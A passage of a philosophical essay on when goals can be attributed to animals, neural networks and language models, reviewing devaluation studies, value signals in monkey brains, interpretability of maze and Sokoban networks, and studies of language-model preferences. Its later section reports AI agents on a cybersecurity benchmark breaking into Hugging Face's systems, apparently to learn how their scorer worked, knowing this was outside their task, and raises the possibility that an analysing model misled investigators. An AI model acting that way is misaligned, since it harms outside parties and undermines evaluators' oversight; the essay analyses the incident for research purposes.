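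Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce habits by long training. Two followed Tricomi's experiment, two used a task in which people pressed to avoid something unpleasant, and one tested whether people mistakenly responded for rewards that no longer counted. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome in any of the five.

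Devaluation may be the wrong test for people, because they can easily guess what the experimenter wants them to do once the snack has lost its appeal. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, therefore changed the task so that responding prevented the reward. This is close to a test of Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, and it is the same test that the pigeon failed. It didn't detect any habits in people either.

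*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a recent attempt that did succeed, using a game that people played on their phones in everyday life. Players with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation, as Adams's rats had been. But the players who used the app most enthusiastically, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, which practice alone can't explain. Perhaps someone absorbed in a game keeps noticing what each action achieves, much as a surprise seems to have made Bouton's rats pay attention again.

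The evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits remains much better for rats and mice than for people. Given the failures, we can't assume a human action is a habit just because the person has repeated it many times. But the failures don't show that people always act for the sake of outcomes, since three days in a laboratory is very little practice compared with years of driving the same route to work.

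### Is devaluation just more behaviour?

Suppose one rat has earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever and another has earned 500, and they press at the same rate. The description "It wants pellets and knows that pressing brings them" predicts both rats' behaviour equally well. Then the pellets make both rats ill, and only the rat that earned 100 presses less. A representational realist will say that the rats differed all along, because a state concerned with pellets was guiding only the less practised one, and that devaluing the pellets revealed the difference.

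Dennett could reply that what a rat does after eating bad pellets is also behaviour. The intentional stance predicts that both rats will press less, which is wrong for the practised rat. The attribution was therefore never as good as it looked, and we found this out by making more predictions, without mentioning inner states.

I think this reply works, but it makes mild realism more demanding. If the practised rat had never eaten a bad pellet, predicting its behaviour by assuming it wanted pellets would never have failed. To deny that this rat wanted pellets, a mild realist has to count predictions about situations that never arise. If only the situations the rat actually meets count, then both rats wanted pellets, and the most useful distinction in this research has nothing to do with wanting.

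This evidence also gives representational realism only limited support. If a rat starts pressing the lever less before it has received a bad pellet from it, something in the rat must connect the lever with the pellets and the pellets with the illness. But that connection needn't be a symbol that means *I get pellets*. If Balleine and colleagues are right about the Pavlovian process, an action close to the food might pass the devaluation test without the rat using a belief about what the action does. This is a good reason to require both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria.

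### Looking for value in the brain

Economists describe a person who chooses consistently as if they gave every option a value on a single scale and picked the option with the highest value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that if brains work this way, we should expect to find such values somewhere in the nervous system. A value signal that guided choice would be a promising candidate for part of what representational realists are looking for.

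Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the best-known candidate in 2006. They offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Suppose a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. We can then say that, for this monkey, grape is worth three times as much as apple. As *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) summarises the results, the recordings revealed several groups of cells:

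- *Offer value* cells responded to the value of one of the juices on offer. A cell of this kind might fire faster when the monkey could have more grape juice, whichever juice it went on to choose.
- *Chosen juice* cells responded to which juice the monkey chose.
- *Chosen value* cells responded to the value of whatever it chose, so in our example they would fire equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple.

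We would need these quantities to compare the offers and record the result. Other studies link the region to what the animal currently wants. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes cells there that respond to a smell associated with a particular juice, but respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This is a kind of outcome devaluation in single cells.

In people, brain scans show that activity in the same area varies with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, and the attractiveness of faces. In one study, activity in part of the area followed the rate at which volunteers would trade money for a look at an attractive face. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, describes these findings but questions whether they establish a common currency of value.

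Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021 and argued that brains may not normally calculate values on a single scale. An animal can choose *as if* it did by using simple rules that compare particular features of the options, or by directly learning a policy. For example, a monkey could learn to take the apple juice whenever it is offered more than three drops for each drop of grape. Researchers would calculate the same relative value from its choices as from those of a monkey that did calculate values. Since they then look for cells whose activity matches the values they calculated, they are bound to find some match in any cells that help to apply the policy, or that simply respond more to offers the monkey finds exciting.

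Ng and Russell's problem also arises in brains, because a reward function can fit an animal's behaviour without the animal having one. We can't answer Hayden and Niv by recording from more cells. Even activity that matched the behaviour perfectly might not cause that behaviour, just as a barometer doesn't cause the weather. We have to change the cells' activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

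In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while they were choosing between offers. A weak current biased the monkeys' choices in the way the researchers had predicted if it raised the values of the offers. A stronger current made the choices more erratic, as if the monkeys could no longer work out the values or compare them. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) gave evidence that the region helps compare the values as well as set them.

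So activity in the orbitofrontal cortex affects what monkeys choose, but it is less clear that it does so *because* it represents value. An electrode excites every cell near it, including any that apply a learned policy, and exciting those cells would also change the animal's choices. The best evidence that the activity represents value is that the bias went in the predicted direction. Hayden and Niv would have to show that a policy without values predicts the same bias.

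Experiments that switch off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex have been less consistent. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the medial part had no effect on choices, and adds that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex often don't seem to encode value independently of other information. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that switching off a more lateral part in mice badly disrupted their choices between juices. Supporters of the value theory can reasonably reply that these are different areas, and that the theory was mainly about the central part in monkeys.

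The value signals may also be spread across the brain. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) also lists them in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and part of the thalamus, and notes that interfering with each of these areas affects decisions. Some neuroscientists conclude that no single area computes values and passes them to the rest of the brain. On their view, many areas produce a choice together, each promoting some options and suppressing others, and signals that look like value arise in the process. The brain could still represent values in that case, since the robot Toto represented its destination without a central controller. But it would be harder to say which signal is the animal's valuation, particularly if the signals conflicted.

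Even a genuine value signal would be only part of a goal. If a chosen value cell fires equally for grape and apple, we can't learn from it which juice the monkey wants. The chosen juice cells come closer, but the corresponding cells in mice responded to the *side* the mouse chose, not to the juice. A representational realist who looks inside a mouse to settle whether it wants cheese or the left-hand arm might therefore find a good signal for the left-hand arm, even though the mouse went there only for the juice.

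To show that a brain represents a goal in the representational realist's sense, an experimenter would have to change the signal for one outcome without changing the signals for others. Everything the animal does to get that outcome should then change, and nothing else should. Devaluation can target a single outcome, but it works through the animal's stomach and doesn't show which cells matter. Electrical stimulation reaches the cells directly, but the cells for different juices are mixed together in the orbitofrontal cortex, so the current can't target only the cells for grape juice.

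## Evidence from trained networks and language models

Every inner state of an artificial neural network is a number stored in a computer. Researchers can change any of these numbers and leave the rest alone, a level of precision they can't achieve with an electrode in a monkey's brain.

### A network that sometimes goes to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network that behaves rather like the light-and-dark mouse. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to navigate simulated mazes by rewarding it whenever it reached a piece of cheese, which they always put somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

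During training, "the network wants cheese" and "the network wants to get to the top right corner" predicted nearly the same behaviour. Mini and colleagues tested the two descriptions against each other by putting the cheese elsewhere. The network went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

They then collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. It did so less often when the cheese was further from the corner or further from the fork, with the distance from the fork measured either in steps or in a straight line. A statistical model using these three distances correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of the mazes held back for testing. "It wants cheese" gains 0.14 bits per maze by the formula we used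 for the mouse, and adding the distances raises the gain to 0.33.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. This description is short and works in new mazes, so it isn't empty. It also covers more than a list of habits would, because the walls are different in every maze and "goes to the cheese" applies to thousands of different sequences of turns. But the network's preference shifts gradually with distance, with no clear switch like the mouse's lighting, and the description is still wrong about one maze in six.

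The network seemed more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even when the walk was just as long. This is odd behavior for a cheese-seeker, since only the number of steps affects how soon it gets the cheese. Mini and colleagues were less sure of the effect of straight-line distance than of the effect of the number of steps.

### Editing the position of the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze.

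In 200 mazes, replacing the cheese channels' numbers with those from another maze changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent if it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been close to zero. A broader comparison, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference. Numbers from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese's position clearly accounts for some of the cheese channels' influence, but they also carry something else.

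The researchers could also insert a false position for the cheese. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often made the network move past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was, on average, to take each correct step towards a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

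These figures aren't success rates, because a network with a 0.695 chance of taking each correct step would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 3 per cent of the time, although it might still get there after a detour. The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must track cheese in other ways that the researchers hadn't found.

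### A false belief or a new desire?

Mini and colleagues say the channels represent a goal, but the results fit at least as well with the channels representing a belief about where the cheese is. A misleading smell of cheese could send a real mouse to the wrong part of a maze without changing what it wanted. The edited network may likewise be going where it "thinks" the cheese is.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector, the network often behaved exactly as it did in the maze without cheese. Adding the vector didn't make the network pursue the cheese more, although we might expect it to if the vector measured how much the network wanted cheese.

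They made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version where the network could get further into the top right corner. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority the corner has, which would be closer to a desire. But the vector could also carry the information that there is a path to the corner, which is a belief again.

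A network given both edits ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This suggests two partly separate influences on its moves. But they aren't context-bound policies in the strict sense, because both seem to affect the same choice, and the stronger one determines the move.

If the channels contain only the cheese's position, the desire for cheese may be just the way later layers turn that position into moves. The goal would then be only implicit in a built-in rule, which is the case that caused trouble for Fodor. The equivalent of outcome devaluation would be to change what the network does with its information about the cheese without changing the information itself.

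### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Some networks that learned the game by trial and error behave as if they plan ahead. For example, they solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving. Complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside one of these networks in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

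The researchers guessed that the network would store two predictions about every square of the eight-by-eight board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. To test this, they trained probes, very simple programs that predict these directions from the 32 numbers a layer of the network holds for each square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Without this comparison, a probe's success might have come from computing the moves itself rather than from reading predictions stored in the network.

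Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form paths from the boxes to the targets. Several paths grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, its predictions became more accurate as it continued to calculate.

They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's numbers to the network's own to mark the squares on the short route as ones the network would never use, and the start of the long route with the direction they wanted. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, editing one of the network's three layers at a time, and compared the results with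 those from adding random numbers of a similar size.

| Route changed | Numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random numbers also made the player take the longer route in about three levels out of ten, though this varied a lot between attempts. Disturbing the squares on the short route may therefore sometimes be enough to make the network avoid it. The probe's numbers worked much more often, so the network must be using the predictions to choose its moves.

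The behavioural evidence matches the internal evidence here. Bush and colleagues examined the network repeatedly early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its predictions well. A score based on behaviour alone, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, couldn't have distinguished planning from rules of thumb that produced the same moves.

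*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban. The network stores its future moves in particular channels, and small sets of weights extend each path according to how a move would change the position. These weights form part of a model of the game. The researchers found this model inside the network, whereas the world-model theorems recover one from a policy. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path, erasing the last few steps and letting another route take over.

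Brooks's robot Toto similarly found its way without a central controller, by spreading activation through a map from its destination. Evidently, a system can use many small local operations to search for a way to reach an outcome. But these operations constantly affect one another, so a network that plans like this isn't made of context-bound policies.

The edits changed how the network solved a level, but it still put the boxes on the targets. This is good evidence that the network represents the means to its goal. The goal itself may consist only in the fact that the search starts from boxes and targets. A researcher could try to make the network treat an empty square as a target and see whether it pushes a box there. If it did, that might again show only that the network had a false belief about where the targets were.

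### What a complete record leaves open

Researchers can also examine the same network at every stage of its training, so they know its whole history. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, that history helps determine what the network's inner states mean.

Even a complete training history may not settle what a network's states are for. Every time the maze network earned a reward, it had reached both the cheese and the top right corner. On Millikan's theory, we could therefore say that training preserved a way of getting to the cheese, to the corner, or to cheese in the corner. The eleven channels follow the cheese when it moves, which shows what they indicate, but theorists could still disagree about what the network's moves are meant to achieve.

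Even when researchers can read every number in a network, they may not know what to look for. Bush and colleagues had to guess which predictions the network might store before they could train probes to find them. Mini and colleagues picked out channels by eye and missed some of the ways the network tracks cheese. If researchers look for a representation of a goal and don't find one, the network may still have one in a form they didn't consider.

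### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A language model learns to predict how text continues, and its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. We can therefore ask it what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about their preferences, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B".

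If a model chooses parrots over cats, cats over dogs and dogs over parrots, no ranking fits its answers. A model that answered at random would produce such a cycle for a quarter of all sets of three options, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rarer in more capable models and fell below 1 per cent in the largest.

They also fitted a utility function, which gives each event *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

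P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*. If two events differ in value by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time. This function fitted the answers of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and aren't just repeating opinions from their training data.

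The result shows that the larger models have a fairly stable ranking, but a ranking needn't reflect a goal. A program that always chose the alphabetically first description would never produce a cycle. A model that had learned to copy one person's opinions would be as consistent as that person. To show that a model has a goal in the sense used here, we would need to see it act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, including when copying someone's opinions would lead it to do something else.

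Another problem is that a model's answers can vary with how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, so they present each pair of options in both orders and pool the answers. After pooling, a model that always chooses the first option would seem indifferent between every pair. The rule "it picks the first option" would predict every answer, a gain of one bit per choice over chance, while the utility function would do no better than chance. The larger models can't simply be following this rule, because even after pooling their preferences were much firmer than a coin toss would produce. But swapping the options is only one way to change a question. A model made of context-bound policies might follow one ranking when we ask what it prefers and another when we ask it to spend money.

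### Scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach consistency from the other side. They ask whether models that do something unintended are pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as its errors become less consistent.

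Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

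These findings are compatible with the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found. Choosing between two short descriptions by typing one letter is easy because it doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, and larger models are more consistent on easy tasks. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, its answer was different almost every time. The model's ranking of outcomes might be stable when it picks between two options but have little influence on what it writes in open-ended answers.

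Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time because it has learned a false fact. Scattered answers don't rule out a goal either. Someone who wants to avoid a dinner party may give a different excuse each time. As Bennett argued, reaching one outcome by many routes is a good sign of a goal, but a measure based only on the excuses would count the variation as incoherence.

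The score also depends on what we count as the same task. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and we represent a left turn as (1, 0) and a right turn as (0, 1). In the dark, the light-and-dark mouse always turns left, so all its error is bias and it scores 0. If we switch the light on and off at random and don't count the lighting as part of the task, its average turn is (½, ½). The squared bias and the variance are then both ½, so it scores 0.5, even though neither of its mechanisms has become less reliable. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples that came before each science question, so if the examples triggered different context-bound policies, the resulting differences in answers would also have counted as variance.

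### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, each a separate run of a language model that could use tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

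METR relied mostly on about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. The records included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. METR had other AI agents read the records of 100 runs that joined at the busiest time and label the reasons given in each. These agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 runs and an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts in 89. At least 86 runs therefore had both labels, so we can't tell from these counts which motive mattered more. When METR's agents chose a main motive for each run, they picked the scorer in about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records in about 30 per cent. METR adds that the two were often hard to tell apart.

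The agents' knowledge before the break-in is better evidence. They had already found a way to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, and many were convinced that the intended way of solving their task was impossible. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have submitted them and stopped. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't actually set up such a check.

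If we attribute to the agents a desire to pass and a false belief about the scorer, we can predict that they would look for information about the scorer. The facts alone don't explain their efforts, since they already had what they needed to pass. The mouse that runs to the empty corner where it found cheese yesterday is a similar case.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. METR's staff couldn't check most of the labels, and found that the AI agents doing the analysis often made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view in whichever run they were reading. The model that did the analysis was also one of the two involved in the break-in, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In many runs, the model joined without a clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help, looking for something interesting.

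METR also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access, researchers could try a kind of devaluation experiment: convince an agent that nobody would check how it had obtained its answer, and see whether it lost interest in the scorer. They could also delete a sentence about the scorer from its chain of thought and let it continue, to test whether its written reasons affected what it did. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't see their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to mislead the scorer, but the reasons they wrote still might not be why they acted.

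Hägele and colleagues predicted that when AI systems fail on long tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hundreds of agents in this incident spent days on something their instructions ruled out. One incident can't show which kind of failure is more common, but this one shows that models newer than those Hägele and colleagues tested can pursue an unintended aim for a long time.

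The agents were less consistent about ethics. Many recognised that the break-in was outside their task and took part anyway. Yet METR describes a case in which ethical concerns stopped agents from emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a much smaller offence. A single goal of behaving ethically doesn't explain this well. It looks more like the agents had a policy against deceiving people that didn't apply when they attacked a computer.

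### Is interpretation enough?

On Dennett's view, the agents wanted to understand the scorer if the best predictive interpretation of them includes that desire. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, raises the same issue about ordinary conversation. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe the listener may be able to tell them. Frankish asks whether a chatbot answers for reasons of this kind or only produces text mechanically.

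In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have inner representations and whether they have dispositions to act. On the first question, they argue that language models satisfy key conditions of every major kind of theory of representation the two consider, including theories based on what a state indicates, what causes it, whether its structure mirrors the world and, like Millikan's, what it is for. If they are right, representational realists can't dismiss a model's desires on the ground that nothing inside it represents anything. But the second question matters too, because a network like the maze network may represent only where the cheese is.

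One way to deny that language models have desires is to compare them to photocopiers, which only pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, because a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. They then raise what they call the novel reference problem. If a model makes up a name for something that nobody has named before, no human text has used the name for that thing, so it is hard to see where the name gets its meaning. A mild realist can easily answer that the model intended to name the thing, if supposing so predicts how it later uses the name.

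By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning. They hold that the words could have one only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If this argument is right, the answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected don't state any preferences, even if they fit a ranking neatly.

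Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is a weaker objection to attributing goals on the basis of actions. The agents in July got into Hugging Face's computers whether or not their messages meant anything, so we can ask what outcome they were working towards without treating any of those messages as sincere. A mild realist would also reject the claim that models can't have the relevant intentions, provided that attributing them helps to predict what the models do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need a reason to require more than successful prediction, as does any representational realist.

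### The model or the character

Even if successful prediction is enough to justify attributing a goal, we have to decide whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. Suppose we ask a language model to play chess as a character who secretly wants to lose. We will predict its moves best by assuming that somebody wants to lose, but it isn't obvious that the model does, since a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting anybody dead.

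A model that can play many characters resembles a patchwork, with its instructions in the same role as the light in the mouse's maze. Within one conversation, the character's goal may be enough to predict the model's behaviour. To cover every conversation, we could say that the model's goal is to play whatever part it has been given. This risks becoming another empty goal, because any behaviour could be part of some character. It would not be empty if it predicted what the model does when the part conflicts with something else, such as when staying in character means giving the user dangerous advice.

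We could test the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found by asking the model about the same 500 events while it plays a miser, a monk and a pirate. We would have more reason to attribute a preference to the model if it persisted across all the characters or repeatedly interfered with how the model played them, and no reason to if it changed with every character.

About 95 per cent of the agents in METR's case were runs of a single model, but it would be odd to say that the model itself wanted to understand the scorer, since a run with an easy task would have had no need to. The goal seems to belong to particular runs in a particular situation, or perhaps to the group. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which we wouldn't expect if each wanted only to pass. But some of them had already concluded that they had almost no chance of passing, so they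 may have given up little by taking the risk.

A representational realist would want to know whether different characters use the same machinery, as the Sokoban network uses the same channels for every route it plans. Researchers might find a state in a language model that represents the outcome to be achieved, whichever character the model is playing. They could then change what that state represents and see whether the miser began to give his money away. If he did, that would be evidence that the model has a general way of pursuing goals and that the character only determines which goal it pursues. If each character relied on separate machinery, the goals would be more like those of the mouse's two mechanisms, and we would have less reason to look for a goal that belonged to the model as a whole.
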